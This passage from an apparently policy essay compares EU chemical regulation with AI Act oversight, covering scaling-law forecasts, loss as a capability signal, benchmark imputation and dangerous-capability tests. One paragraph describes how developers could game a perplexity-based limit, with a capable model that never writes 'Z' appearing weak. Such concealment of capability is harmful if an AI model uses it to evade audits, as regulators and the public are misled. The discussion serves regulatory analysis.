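*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested whether results from models trained with less compute could predict the result of the model trained with the most. On one benchmark, the forecasts were useful only if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. By that standard, the company in the example would need results from models trained with around 8 × 10²² operations, which it should be able to afford if it can pay for the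 full model.

Forecasts can also start from an unfinished model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, to forecast a measure related to its reasoning scores. The forecasts extended to about four times the compute in the first stage of training, but only about twice the compute in later training. The shorter range is a problem for regulators because later training can add a lot of capability.

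Compute is much less informative when the models come from different companies. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that later training produces large differences between models with similar compute. An outsider who knew only that a model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations couldn't predict its abilities with much confidence.

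Loss avoids some of these problems because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But past trends in loss can be misleading. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the decline.

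It is also unclear which abilities appear at a given loss, and a regulator looking for signs of a severe capability needs to know that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Developers could also manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on ordinary text and so look extremely weak. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. A chemical company can misreport a molecule's structure, but a laboratory can check the reported structure against a sample.

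Read-across from similar substances also has a rough equivalent for AI models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half the benchmark scores of each of 84 AI models and predicted them from the remaining data. The median error was 7.6%, and 74 models had errors below 15%. This method could greatly reduce the number of tests a company runs, but the company would still have to run some. An error of 7.6% on a score of 76 is almost six points, which could make a model appear to match a leading model that scores 80.

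The task behind these results was very different from that of the (Q)SAR tools in the first blind Ames trial, even if the results may look better. Those tools had to pick out individual hazardous chemicals, while the AI researchers mostly predicted average scores for well-studied types of models. Nobody seems to have run a similarly large blind trial of forecasts for dangerous AI capabilities, so their rates of false alarms and missed hazards are unknown.

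Prediction may also matter less for AI than for chemicals. Companies use (Q)SAR models partly to avoid expensive tests and animal testing. Many AI benchmarks run automatically, so once a model exists, a regulator could often ask for test results instead of a forecast. Forecasts remain useful for deciding what precautions to take during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

### Agreed hazards and tests

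EU law defines hazard classes for chemicals and sets criteria for each. A company that suspects its substance is a mutagen can look up what evidence would place it in category 1B. Experts may disagree about a particular study, but they use the same criteria to judge it.

AI has no equivalent hazard classes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers specify dangerous capabilities in their own safety frameworks, such as the ability to help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU's designation criteria don't set a level at which any capability becomes dangerous, so two companies could get the same test result and disagree about whether it was grounds for suspicion.

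Automatic benchmarks may not be enough to establish whether an AI model is dangerous. A *threat simulation* measures the danger more closely. In the Forum's biological weapons example, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This takes more time and people than an automatic test, so regulators would probably want to reserve it for models that simpler tests had flagged.

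The Commission could make the designation criteria more precise without a new law. Article 52 of the AI Act lets it specify and update them through delegated acts, so it could perhaps name severe capabilities and say what evidence would count. Requiring companies below the threshold to justify lighter duties would probably need an amendment to the Act, because the current procedure leaves designation to the Commission.

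Companies would also need tests that could show a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, such tests are running out for the strongest models. If a model fails most of a test of the easier steps in a cyberattack, its developer has good evidence that it can't carry out the whole attack. The test no longer provides an upper limit on the model's abilities once the model passes nearly everything.

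Under a rule like Annex III, a developer in that position would struggle to justify lighter duties. That seems reasonable for a model close to the frontier, but harder to defend for a weaker model that passed only because the test was too easy. Regulators would therefore have to replace tests as models improved.
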